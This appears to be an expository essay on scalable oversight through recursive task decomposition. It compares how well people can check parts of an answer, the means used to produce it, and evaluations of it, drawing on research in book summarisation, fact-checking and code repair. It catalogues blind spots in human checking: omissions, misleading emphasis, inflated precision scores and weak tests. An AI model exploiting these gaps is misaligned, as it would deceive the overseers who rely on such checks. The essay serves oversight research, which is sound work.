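# Which subtasks can a human check? Parts of an answer and means to it in recursive task decomposition

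## Parts, means, and what it takes to check them

Scalable oversight is a family of methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. Many of these methods rely on recursive decomposition, in which someone splits a large task into smaller and smaller subtasks until a person can do or judge each one directly. These final subtasks are called leaves. The judge, who evaluates the leaves, is either a person or a weaker AI model standing in for one. People use the judge's verdicts to train the AI system or to decide whether to trust its work.

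Such methods are needed because a long piece of work takes more hours to read than anyone will spend on it, and a specialised one calls for knowledge that most readers lack. Developers of language models have relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that people rate highly. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave in February 2023 while at OpenAI, Jan Leike described the problem as two lines on a graph, one for the difficulty of the tasks that AI systems can do, which rises with AI progress, and one for the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate, which does not. He expected training on human ratings to start failing about where the lines cross. He gave the example of a language model that writes an entire code base containing subtle bugs that a human reviewer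 would probably miss.

Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI set out the remedy in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A person splits a parent task into subtasks that meet two conditions: each is simpler than the parent, and having the responses to them would help a person give a training signal for the parent. Repeating this step produces a tree whose leaves are simple enough for a person to demonstrate or evaluate. Wu and colleagues left open how far natural tasks allow this. Their second condition is also loose, because a subtask can help in quite different ways.

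### One report, three kinds of subtask

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for a report comparing two blood thinners, drugs that prevent clots but increase bleeding, for patients over 75. Writing the paragraph on bleeding rates is a component subtask because its output appears in the final answer. Choosing the search terms for finding clinical trials is an instrumental subtask because the terms shape the report without appearing in it. An evaluation subtask helps a person judge a finished answer. Here, that could mean looking for the draft's weakest claim so that a doctor can decide how far to rely on the rest.

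None of these labels is standard. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to spend more computation on a question, uses "evaluation subtasks" in a similar sense, for steps in which a model checks whether the documents it retrieved and the predictions it made are useful for the problem. The labels describe the role of a piece of work rather than the activity itself. For example, medical reviews often print their search strategy in a methods section, which makes the search terms a component. Readers can then see the terms, but printing them doesn't show whether they were good ones.

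### Correct, relevant, and well combined

A person who checks a subtask faces three separate questions, and a good answer to one of them settles little about the others.

An output is locally correct if it meets the subtask's own specification. If the paragraph was supposed to report the rate of major bleeding in each trial, a checker can compare its numbers with those in the trial reports.

A subtask is relevant if it was the right one to do, given the whole task. A flawless paragraph on bleeding in adults of all ages is of little use to a doctor whose patient is 82. Yang and colleagues note that a language model that plans its own subtasks may skip necessary ones or add irrelevant ones. Skipped subtasks are harder to notice because they leave no output to check.

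Aggregation combines the sub-answers into an answer to the larger task, and it can fail even when every sub-answer is right. In an invented example, a hospital has records of 1,000 patients on drug A, of whom 800 are frail, and 1,000 on drug B, of whom 200 are frail. Among frail patients, 10% bleed on A and 12% on B; among the others, 2% bleed on A and 3% on B. Drug A is safer in both groups, but a writer who pools the records will count 84 bleeds on A and 48 on B, and recommend B. Checking each of the four percentages would not expose the mistake, because they are all correct.

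The research project *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks* calls the general form of this problem "part-to-whole generalisation". The question is whether good conduct on the subtasks implies good conduct in the entire answer. The project trains a model to split a task into pieces that a weaker model can manage, and the training target is a correct final answer once the pieces are recombined. This training requires tasks whose final answers someone can already check, and those are not the tasks that make oversight difficult.

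### Why checking might be easier than doing

Decomposition saves effort only if judging a piece of work takes less skill or time than producing it. Leike treats it as a general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Computer scientists widely believe that for some problems a computer can verify a solution quickly but cannot find one quickly. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and a shopper can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. A programmer told which line of code fails, and on which input, can confirm the bug far more easily than find it. In another talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike extends the principle to AI systems that help a person evaluate. Such an assistant also has an easier job than the system under evaluation, so its own work is easier to evaluate.

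He allows exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing one's name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. (An audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, because only the key holder can make one and anyone can verify it.) He was also unsure whether anyone has a good way to tell good economic policy from bad.

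The principle is comparative, which limits its use for oversight. A layman may find it easier to judge a heart operation than to perform one, and still judge it badly. Oversight depends on checkability, meaning how accurately and quickly a given person can tell whether a subtask was done well. Some of the examples are also convincing because people can see how the result works in practice, as the smartphone buyer can by using the phone for a week. The doctor with the report on blood thinners has to judge it without waiting to see which patients bleed.

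How easily people can check a task depends largely on whether it has a clear standard. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, adopts Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. One of the paper's examples is proving a mathematical result. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they do over what a research paper implies. Crisp and fuzzy are ends of a spectrum. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, though hardly anyone could write down the rule they use. The troublesome ones are those where human judgement is systematically flawed, which the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.

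Joe Carlsmith, in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research* (2025), similarly ranks research on making AI systems behave as intended by how hard it is to evaluate. Tasks where success means raising a number are easiest. Empirical work that resembles normal science comes next, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about it because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. Conceptual research is harder because the main way to check it is for people to think about it.

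The same piece of work can receive both a crisp verdict and a fuzzy one. METR's *Research Update* (2025), from an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes a study in which agents attempted 18 issues from two open-source software projects. METR scored the results both with automatic tests that the original programmers had written and by manual review against a rubric. It did this because it suspected that AI systems are much more capable where automatic scoring is possible. If so, scores from automatic tests would overstate how useful the systems are elsewhere.

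The report on blood thinners also mixes crisp and fuzzy components within a single paragraph. "Major bleeding occurred in 3% of patients" is crisp, given the source, while "This risk is acceptable for most patients over 75" is fuzzy.

### The case for parts, and two reasons to doubt it

There is a plausible argument that components are easier to check than instrumental subtasks, but this is a hypothesis. No published work appears to state it in these terms, and no experiment appears to have compared the two kinds of subtask directly.

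A part of an answer inherits the standard of the whole. If a good report is accurate, clear and useful to a doctor, so is a good paragraph, and the checker doesn't need a new standard for it. The doctor also sees the paragraph and can compare it with the trials and with clinical experience. Search terms can't be checked this way, because their value is the difference between the report they lead to and the report other terms would have led to. When the system chooses the terms, neither report exists, so the checker must predict both, and even afterwards only one of them is there to read. Worse, a checker can hardly tell that the search missed an important trial without already knowing of the trial, and the purpose of the search was to find such trials.

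Evaluation subtasks fall between the two. If an assistant says that the claim about kidney disease is weak, the doctor can check this by reading the claim, but to check that it is the *weakest* claim in the report, the doctor would have to examine all the others too.

The work closest to the hypothesis draws a different distinction. Ought, a research organisation that studied how to break reasoning into small and mostly independent tasks, places AI systems on a spectrum in *Factored Cognition*. People supervise the reasoning steps in process-based systems, at one end, and the final results in outcome-based systems, at the other. Reasoning steps in this sense include both parts and means. Anthropic's *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning* (2023) remarks that the process behind an output is often easier to evaluate than the output itself, which seems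 to count against the hypothesis. The remark has some merit. A reader given only the statement that a drug prevents 12 strokes per thousand patients cannot check it, but a reader who has the calculation can go through it line by line, provided that the written calculation is the one that produced the number. The remark does not refute the hypothesis, though, because it compares the steps with the whole answer rather than a means with a part of similar size. It does show that appearing in the answer is not enough to make something checkable.

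There are two more direct reasons for doubt. One is that a checker may need the whole report to judge a part of it. Suppose a paragraph describes the extra bleeding on drug A as "slight". Whether that word is fair depends on how many strokes the drug prevents, which is stated in another paragraph. Or suppose two paragraphs use different definitions of major bleeding, each faithful to its own source. A checker who sees one paragraph at a time will pass both. Showing the checker more of the report fixes the problem, but takes up the time that splitting the report had saved.

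The other reason is that a means can have an exact test. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) describes a training method in which one AI model, the proposer, composes training tasks by interacting with software applications. The method rewards the proposer for declaring subtasks, so the proposer might pad its tasks with useless ones. To measure this padding, the researchers used backward program slicing, which starts from a program's final result and traces back through everything the result depends on. Any step that the trace never reaches did not contribute. With the subtask reward, the proposer's action sequences stayed about as long as before. They made fewer calls to the applications on average, and a larger fraction of the interactions contributed to the final task.

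Here a mechanical test can show whether a means is relevant, so nobody needs to forecast anything. The test shows only whether a step fed into the result, not whether another step would have worked better, and it requires work that takes the form of a program with explicit dependencies. For search terms, only a rougher test is available. A librarian can take ten trials that specialists already know about and count how many the search retrieves. A low count shows that the search is poor, but a high count is weaker evidence that it is good, because well-known trials are probably the easiest to find.

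### How small errors add up

Even if every subtask is easy to check, a decomposition needs many subtasks to be right. If a task has *n* subtasks, each correct with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is *p*ⁿ. When each subtask is 98% likely to be correct, that chance is about 67% for 20 subtasks, just below one half for 35, and about 13% for 100.

By the same formula, a 90% chance that all twenty subtasks are right requires each to be right about 99.5% of the time. A checker who finds and repairs three of every four errors, without adding new ones, would cut the error rate from 2% to 0.5% and reach that target.

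*Factored Cognition*, a post from the open research group EleutherAI, shows the decline in an old model, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. When GPT-3 worked through nested arithmetic expressions step by step, it got 66% right at one level of nesting, 39% at two and 17% at three. Newer models make far fewer mistakes per step, so these percentages are out of date, but the shape of the decline follows from multiplying the chances of getting each step right. Splitting the problem still worked better than having GPT-3 give the answer directly, which scored 15%, 4% and 2% on the same three levels.

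Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, the chance that twenty subtasks at 98% each are all right could be anywhere from 60%, if no two errors fall in the same report, to 98%, if the subtasks always fail together. AI systems with similar training tend to make the same errors, which matters most when someone combines their findings as separate evidence. Also, not every task requires every piece to be right. One wrong date, for example, seldom ruins a report.

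Still, decomposition may not help even when each subtask is easier for people to judge correctly than the main task, a condition that Bowkis and colleagues claim is enough for it to remain useful. Suppose a doctor judges whole reports correctly 70% of the time. If the doctor instead gives twenty separate verdicts, each much easier and 98% reliable, and a single wrong one is enough to spoil the total, the result is slightly worse than judging the whole report directly.

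Where errors occur matters as well as how many there are. Yang and colleagues observe that when subtasks form a sequence, mistakes in earlier steps can carry over into later ones. A wrong figure in the paragraph on bleeding may damage that paragraph and the conclusion. The choice of search terms comes before all the paragraphs, so a bad choice can damage every one. A checker with an hour therefore has good reason to spend much of it on the terms, even if they are harder to judge.

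## Book summaries and factual reports: subtasks that appear in the answer

If parts of an answer are easier to check than means to it, the advantage should be clearest when the answer is little more than its parts put together, as is nearly the case with book summaries and factual reports. In both, a person can compare a short piece of text with its source to see whether they agree.

### Summarising a book from the bottom up

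For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu and colleagues trained models from the GPT-3 family that could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. The training books, mostly fiction, averaged more than 100,000 words. A fixed program therefore cut each book into passages of around 600 tokens, at chapter breaks or blank lines where possible, and the model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarised the result as though it were another passage of the book. They repeated this until a single summary remained. An average book had about 200 passages at the bottom level and 20 groups above them, usually with two further levels on top. With each passage, the model also received as many summaries of the preceding text as would fit.

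Because the program did the splitting, labellers had to judge only the summaries, not the model's choice of subtasks. They first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. Later they chose the better of two model summaries, and the researchers used these choices for reinforcement learning. The labellers' instructions listed three main criteria: a summary should include what is important and leave out what is not, be faithful to the text, and make sense on its own. For higher-level summaries, they also looked for larger arcs and themes rather than a list of events.

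A labeller needed about two and a half minutes to read a passage and another minute and a half to compare two summaries of it. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours on average. Labellers saved time by not reading the whole book. At the bottom level they read a passage from it, and one level up they read the joined summaries and judged the new summary against those alone. If a passage summary had the wrong brother inheriting the house, a faithful summary one level up would repeat the mistake and still deserve a good rating. Wu and colleagues would have liked to let labellers consult the book and use the lower summaries only as an aid. They chose the simpler arrangement because the models could not take in enough text and the labellers' task would have been harder.

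Training started with the opening passages of each book, because the higher tasks make little sense until the summaries below them are passable. It then added the first joined summary, and finally tasks from anywhere in the tree. The last stage helped little, as models trained only on the opening passages and their joined summary handled whole books about as well as models trained on everything. The final large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the researchers had no good explanation for the drop. One possible reason they gave for the weak results was that labellers agreed with each other less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Poor summaries lower in the tree therefore made the tasks above them harder to judge as well as harder to do.

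The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which had been in the training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. The best model received a 6 for more than 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%, but on average its summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. The whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries from any single step. Wu and colleagues point out that the whole-book summaries had accumulated errors from every level. The scores were probably also lower because these labellers had read the book and could see what a summary left out, which the labellers who rated the higher steps could not.

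### An accurate chapter and a missing clue

The most common fault that labellers reported was confusion between characters, where a summary attributed one character's actions to another. Someone who has the passage can often catch that. Labellers also complained that summaries missed the essence of a book. For example, one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

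Some false statements came from a lack of context. In one passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. A labeller with only the passage might well have made the same mistake.

Omissions are harder to catch. In a detective novel, for example, the family doctor might grumble during a long quarrel over a will that he has lost his only pair of reading glasses. The labeller approves the summary "The family quarrels over the will" because it is accurate and includes what any reader would call important at that stage. Two hundred pages later, the doctor claims to have spent that night reading, and the lost glasses prove that he lied. The labeller who reads about the alibi has no summary that mentions the glasses, so the solution to the mystery is lost even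 though every summary met its specification.

Wu and colleagues name mysteries as one difficulty, and as a subtler one the small details scattered over many chapters that may build up to love or resentment, though no single detail is important enough for its own chapter's summary. Summarizing any one chapter more carefully would not solve this second problem.

A passage summary therefore reports facts and also determines which facts are available at higher levels. Anyone with the passage can check the reporting. Selecting the facts resembles choosing search terms for the report on blood thinners, because the value of the selection depends on what turns out to be useful in later steps. By the strict definition, passage summaries are not components, because about 200 of them, each up to 128 tokens long, are condensed into a final summary of at most 384 tokens, and almost all of their text is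 lost. The facts that reach the final summary are parts of the answer, but selecting them was a means to producing it.

A small test in the paper's appendix fits this reading. The researchers ran the procedure again with a question about the book added at every step, to guide what the model took from each passage. They judged that the resulting texts correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for the ordinary summaries. Some of the gain may come from the last step, where the model could use the question to shape its text into an answer. The method also takes more compute, since each question needs a new run through the whole book. And because someone has to know the question in advance, it doesn't fit the situation of a person reading a detective novel, who does not know it.

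### Reports, one claim at a time

The paragraphs of a factual report stay in the answer, so a checker can work on the same text the reader gets. Sewon Min and colleagues described an influential procedure for this in *FActScore* (2023). Someone first breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain a single piece of information. A checker then decides whether a chosen source supports each one. The text's score is the share of its facts that are supported, and a model's overall score is the average over the questions it answers. Min and colleagues began with human checkers, then automated the work because it was slow and costly.

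*OpenFActScore* (2025), which describes an open-source version of the method, lists three assumptions behind it: whether the source supports a fact is not open to debate, every fact counts equally, and pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. All three would be doubtful for the report on blood thinners, because trials of the same drug can disagree and a wrong death rate matters more than a wrong year of approval.

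Splitting can also change what a sentence means. "The drug halves strokes in patients over 75" might become "The drug halves strokes", a broader claim that a source could contradict even though the original was right. Such changes may be rare in practice. For *VetScore* (2026), a system that checks answers to veterinary questions, researchers examined how the system had split 120 pieces of text and found faults in 11. Five of these slightly changed the meaning, and none dropped or invented a claim. Correcting the faulty splits by hand changed the scores only slightly.

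Even a clean split does not always make checking more accurate. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) note in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that fact-checking systems increasingly split texts into claims, although some earlier studies found that this improved performance and others found that it reduced it. Most of the evidence concerns automated checkers, so its lessons for people are inferences.

Whether splitting a claim helps depends partly on whether each piece comes with its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports results in F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. On one dataset, splitting raised F1 by about 0.06 when every sub-claim had matching evidence. When the checker received the same evidence for every sub-claim, the gain nearly disappeared, and on another dataset splitting lowered F1 by about 0.07. Something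 similar probably holds for people. A doctor with the right table open can check a narrow claim in seconds, but a doctor who has to look for five sub-claims in the full trial report may be no better off than with the original sentence.

Splitting a claim into questions can also lead the checker to focus on irrelevant facts. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) describes a test in which a language model split claims about numbers into yes-or-no questions. Accuracy fell, mainly because some of the questions concerned side issues and drew the model's reasoning away from the fact at stake, which could happen even if their answers were correct.

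Splitting a claim into separate assertions clearly helps in some cases. If two of a claim's three assertions are true, the evidence for them can obscure the evidence against the third. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives an example about the degeneration of certain brain cells, where checking each assertion alone exposed the false one. The benefit depends on rejecting the whole claim if any assertion is false, since a majority vote over the three verdicts would accept it.

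Checking more pieces also takes more work. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting each claim into two to four facts multiplied the time and cost of checking by two to four but barely changed GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the increase comes from the number of pieces and does not depend on the model.

### People as fact-checkers

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured how well people check facts in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They recruited raters online, without selecting for skill at fact-checking, and had them rate 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. Raters could search the web and rated about 25 sentences an hour. Individual raters matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote among them and 87.7% for an AI fact-checker.

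People still did better than the AI fact-checker on sentences where its confidence was low. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI brought accuracy on the full set to 89.3%.

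The researchers then tried nine ways of showing people the AI's work on the difficult sentences. Unaided raters in this round averaged 69.3% accuracy. Showing raters the search results together with quotations the AI had selected from them raised accuracy to 73.3%, the only significant improvement. When the AI's verdict was right, this help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when the verdict was wrong, it did no measurable harm. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made people less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

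A quotation is a product of instrumental work, since somebody had to search for it and select it. The raters could benefit from it without knowing whether the search had been a good one. They could check the sentence against the quotation themselves, which is harder to do with a confident argument.

Combining the AI's ratings with those of people who saw the evidence gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set. Part of the improvement over 89.3% may be due to practice, because many of the later raters could have taken part before. In a further round, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Showing these practised raters the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the full output, with verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate.

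*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) also found only modest gains, on 1,886 items that ranged from factual claims to detecting deception. On items where the AI had low confidence, showing people its two leading answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. The improvement came mostly from people adopting the AI's correct suggestions rather than from catching its mistakes.

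### Checking reports by AI research agents

These raters worked on sentences from ordinary answers. An AI research agent searches the web and writes a long report on what it finds. One report may contain hundreds of claims that can each take an expert hours to verify. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check such reports. Each specialist proposed six questions from a field in which they had published as first author, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims they were given to check were hidden tests with known answers. The specialists knew there would be tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They got 60.8% of the tests right.

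That figure comes from a test in which the researchers had made about four-fifths of the claims false by altering real sentences, for instance by dropping a qualifier or reversing cause and effect. A checker who rejected every claim would have been right about 80% of the time. The figure mostly reflects how often experts missed a planted error, and their overall accuracy could be quite different on ordinary reports, where a smaller share of the claims is wrong. It is still evidence that a short claim can be hard to check, even for an expert.

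The same experts did much better when their task was to settle disagreements. An AI checker gave its own verdict on the claims, and wherever it disagreed with the current label, the expert decided which side had the stronger evidence. Accuracy on the test claims rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and then 90.9% over three such rounds, each with a better AI checker. The three rounds together took about half as much expert time as the first unaided pass. Some of the gain may come from returning to familiar claims. In 11.2% of cases, both the expert and the AI began with the wrong answer, and the expert never corrected it. Huang and colleagues conclude that auditing can consolidate existing evidence, but new evidence has to come from better checkers.

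Checking citations is a narrower task than checking truth. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) studies mistakes in reports that several AI agents produce together. Under its guidelines, people judge one sentence at a time, only by whether it agrees with the planning agent's plan, the research agents' short notes, and a list of web addresses the agents have verified. If a research agent misread a trial, a sentence that faithfully repeats its note passes, just as a faithful summary of a wrong summary did in the book experiment. This check can show which agent introduced an error, but someone must also check the notes against the trials. According to the guidelines, the citation for a sentence may appear in an earlier paragraph or at the end of the report, so people also have to look beyond the sentence itself.

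Experts do not always agree on what counts as a true claim, either. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists judged AI answers to political questions. Their agreement was 0.39 on whether a single claim was supported and 0.72 on whether a whole answer was politically neutral, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Most of the disagreement about claims came from differences in how strictly the specialists read them. For example, whether "most states" hold some view of the UN Security Council depends on how many have to say so openly.

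This is the opposite of what one would expect if smaller pieces were always more clear-cut. The specialists probably agreed more about neutrality because they judged it with a detailed flowchart of rules, while the rule for claims left more to their discretion. A good standard for judging the whole may therefore improve consistency more than dividing it into smaller pieces with a vague standard, though people who apply the same flowchart can agree and still be wrong.

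### What no single claim shows

Suppose the report on blood thinners contains 20 facts and the sources support 18 of them, for a score of 90%. The author could raise the score to 100% by deleting the two unsupported facts, or by deleting all but the five safest facts. *FActScore* acknowledges that its method measures precision, the share of a text's content that is right, but not recall, the share of what the text should contain that it does contain.

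Checks on the parts of an answer typically fail to catch omissions, because a missing fact, like a skipped subtask, leaves nothing to check. Every sentence in the report can still be true if it leaves out the one trial in which patients over 80 bled twice as often on drug A. Someone looking for such gaps has to go back to the search terms, and so faces the difficulty that checking parts was supposed to avoid.

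There is some direct evidence that reports fail in this way. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) assessed surveys of computational linguistics written by research agents from Google and OpenAI. Both agents did poorly at finding the more valuable papers, although their rate of false information was not especially high. The study covered few reports and the products have changed since, so it shows that the pattern occurs but not how common it is now. The evaluators also knew which papers to expect, but many readers of such a report would not.

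A checklist can help when people know in advance what a complete answer must contain. The hospital could require every report on a blood thinner to cover strokes, major bleeds, deaths and effects on patients with poor kidneys. Anyone could then spot a missing heading. But the checklist includes only what its writers thought of, and it won't show if the section on deaths relies on the wrong trials.

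A report can also mislead through emphasis, even if every number is correct. It might open with the strokes that drug A prevents and mention the extra bleeding only in a late paragraph. The results of Wilde and colleagues suggest how often something similar happens in political answers. Their AI judge marked no claims false in 91.1% of responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but passed only 74.8% of responses for neutrality. Even if every response with a claim marked false also failed on neutrality, at least 16% of all responses failed on neutrality without containing such a claim. The AI judges were imperfect, so the exact share is uncertain.

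Deciding how much weight a true point deserves may also be harder than deciding whether it is true. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed individual points from reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Pairs of scientists agreed on whether a point was correct 85.8% of the time and on how significant it was 59.9% of the time. Chance could explain part of this gap, because significance had three possible answers and correctness had two. One common correction for chance agreement removes the gap (0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance), while another preserves it (0.82 and 0.44).

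Reports also draw conclusions that no single claim can support. "Drug A is the better choice for most patients over 75" depends on several trials and on how many bleeds one is willing to accept to prevent a stroke, and it may not appear in any source. Huang and colleagues observe that checks against cited sources miss uncited claims, which often combine several documents. They add that a citation may be accurate while the source is outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

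Sometimes a report implies a conclusion without stating it. For example, it might state that a hospital switched to drug A in 2019 and that deaths from stroke fell by a fifth over the next year. Both statements can be true and well sourced, but most readers will infer that the drug caused the fall. A checker who receives the sentences one at a time will never see that claim.

Reading the whole report would catch some of these problems, but an overall grade can't replace checking the claims. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, notes that a report can score well on general quality even though some of its citations cannot be verified. A checker with limited time could reasonably read the whole report once for its conclusions and emphasis, then verify the claims on which those conclusions depend. Choosing those claims is itself an evaluation subtask, and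 a checker who chooses poorly can miss the decisive error.

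## Computer programs: functions, tests and plans

Parts of a program are easier to check than parts of a summary or report, because a person can run them. To check a claim in a report, someone has to find a source and compare the two.

Programmers build programs out of functions, named pieces of code that take an input and return an output. Writing a function is a component subtask because the function stays in the finished program. Planning which functions to write is instrumental, and so is debugging. Tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, are usually instrumental too, but they are components if a client orders them with the program.

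### A program with one faulty function

Suppose the hospital wants to know how often its own patients over 75 have major bleeds on drug A. An AI system writes this program:

```python
def over_75(patients):
    return [p for p in patients if p.age >= 75]

def bled(patients):
    return [p for p in patients if p.major_bleed]

def bleeding_rate(patients):
    group = over_75(patients)
    return len(bled(group)) / len(group)
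```

`over_75` picks out the older patients, `bled` picks out those who had a major bleed, and `bleeding_rate` divides the number who bled by the number of older patients. The program gives 3.1%, but the right answer is 3.2%. The hospital asked for the program because it didn't know the rate, so nobody will notice the error from the result.

But anyone can tell that `over_75`, given three patients aged 74, 75 and 76, should return only the last. It returns the last two because it uses `>=` ("at least") instead of `>`. A checker can find this error without reading the other functions or knowing anything about bleeding. The checker can also ignore how the AI system debugged the code, unless a developer wants to reward the system for its intermediate steps.

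The check is easy because the function uses only the list of patients it is given, and its only effect is to return a list. Suppose the program had just as many pieces, but they were three steps that each altered one shared table. A checker could not judge any step alone, because they would need to know how the first step had left the table to say what the second should do, and a fault in one step might only show up in another.

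Testing the three functions won't show whether the hospital should have excluded patients who stopped taking the drug after a week, because that depends on the plan.

### Scoring a split by the help it gives

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, measured how much splitting a faulty program into functions helps people repair it. In competitive programming, contestants write short programs to solve difficult puzzles, and a server runs them on hidden test cases. The researchers had GPT-4, a leading model at the time, write a program for each puzzle and then rewrite it as a set of functions with descriptions. They compared the two versions' outputs on test cases to check that the rewriting had not fixed or added errors. Then a person tried to fix the program.

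They scored each split by its assistive value:

assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ eval(*A*ₜ) d*t*

Here *A*ₜ is the program after the person has worked on it for time *t*, eval is the share of test cases it passes, and *T* is the time allowed. Suppose a program passes 40% of the cases at the start and the person has 30 minutes. If the person fixes it completely at minute 10, the score is 10 × 0.4 + 20 × 1 = 24. If they fix it at minute 25, the score is 25 × 0.4 + 5 × 1 = 15. A split therefore scores well if it lets people repair more of the program, or repair it sooner.

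To show GPT-4 what a helpful split looks like, the researchers first had programmers repair differently split versions of the same programs and comment on what had helped or hindered them. The researchers then selected five pairs in which one split had scored much better and the comments explained why. They put these pairs in GPT-4's prompt as examples, so the main version of the method involved no retraining. GPT-4 then criticised a first attempt at a split, wrote revised versions based on the criticism, and chose the one it predicted would help people most.

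Thirty Python programmers took part in the study, which involved 177 hours of work. Eleven were experts, including six medallists from national or international olympiads. The other 19 could solve medium puzzles on a practice site but rarely the hard ones. For the final test, the researchers randomly chose 30 problems that GPT-4's programs had failed to solve.

Experts fully repaired 56.7% of the original programs and 90% of the split ones. Non-experts fully repaired 30% and 63.3%, so they did slightly better with the split programs than experts did without them. Splitting also cut the time non-experts needed to bring the programs to an average of 68% of test cases passed from 40 minutes to 12, which is 3.3 times as fast. Experts worked 2.4 times as fast. Almost all the benefit came on hard problems. These results are from 2024, and newer models will make different mistakes, but people did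 the repairing, and their abilities change more slowly.

Having more and simpler functions did not explain the gain. The researchers also tried a mechanical rule that turned every loop and if-statement into its own function. This rule produced the most and the simplest functions, but did not help people much.

The helpful splits often put special cases into separate functions. In one program, two functions each handled a special case, and people who saw them side by side quickly realised that a third was missing. In another, the function name `toggle_single_door` revealed an error in the plan, though the code for a single door may have been fine. The program treated each door separately, but the doors in the puzzle affected each other.

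People were poor at predicting which split would make a program easier to repair. When three programmers compared two splits without repairing either, their majority choice was the better one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 with the examples chose correctly 78.1% of the time. Functions are parts of the repaired program, and the choice of a split is a means to it. Wen and colleagues' results therefore give some support to the idea that parts are easier to judge than means, since programmers who could repair functions could not tell which split would help. This is an inference, because repairing a program and choosing between two splits are different tasks with different measures of success.

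### Known faults and unknown ones

Every program in the final test was wrong, and the participants could submit their repairs as they worked and see how they scored on the hidden tests. A judge deciding whether to trust an AI system's code usually doesn't know whether there is a fault to find, and has no such scores to show when the last one is fixed. Wen and colleagues note that they did not test programs with subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

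They did have a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, judge whether GPT-4's programs were correct. On one set of problems, splitting raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 6.1% to 22.4%, still well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

In an older experiment, *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), 28 professional developers and graduate students reviewed code changes for defects, with the changes either left whole or divided into smaller, coherent ones. Dividing the changes led reviewers to report fewer false positives, but it did not help them find more of the actual defects or better understand the purpose of the changes. The study was small enough to miss a modest effect, and dividing a change is different from splitting a program into functions. Still, the two experiments are compatible if splitting mainly helps people who already know that something is wrong.

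### Tests that need checking

Someone who can't read all the code can run tests, but the tests may miss errors. The faulty `over_75` function would pass a test with patients aged 60 and 80. Unlike a machine-checked proof, a passed test covers only the inputs someone thought to try. If an AI system has misread "over 75" as "75 and over", it may make the same mistake in the test, and the faulty function would pass.

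Programmers can check a test by breaking the function on purpose and seeing whether the test fails. This shows only whether the test catches the planted faults, a limit it shares with counting how many well-known trials a search retrieves. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming with AI, reports that AI-written tests are worse at catching faults than human-written ones, even when they run and pass. Part of the evidence comes from companies that sell tools for checking code.

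Some of the best-documented bad tests come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source projects. A model receives the existing code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and its change counts as a solution if it passes hidden tests. When OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each problem to remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

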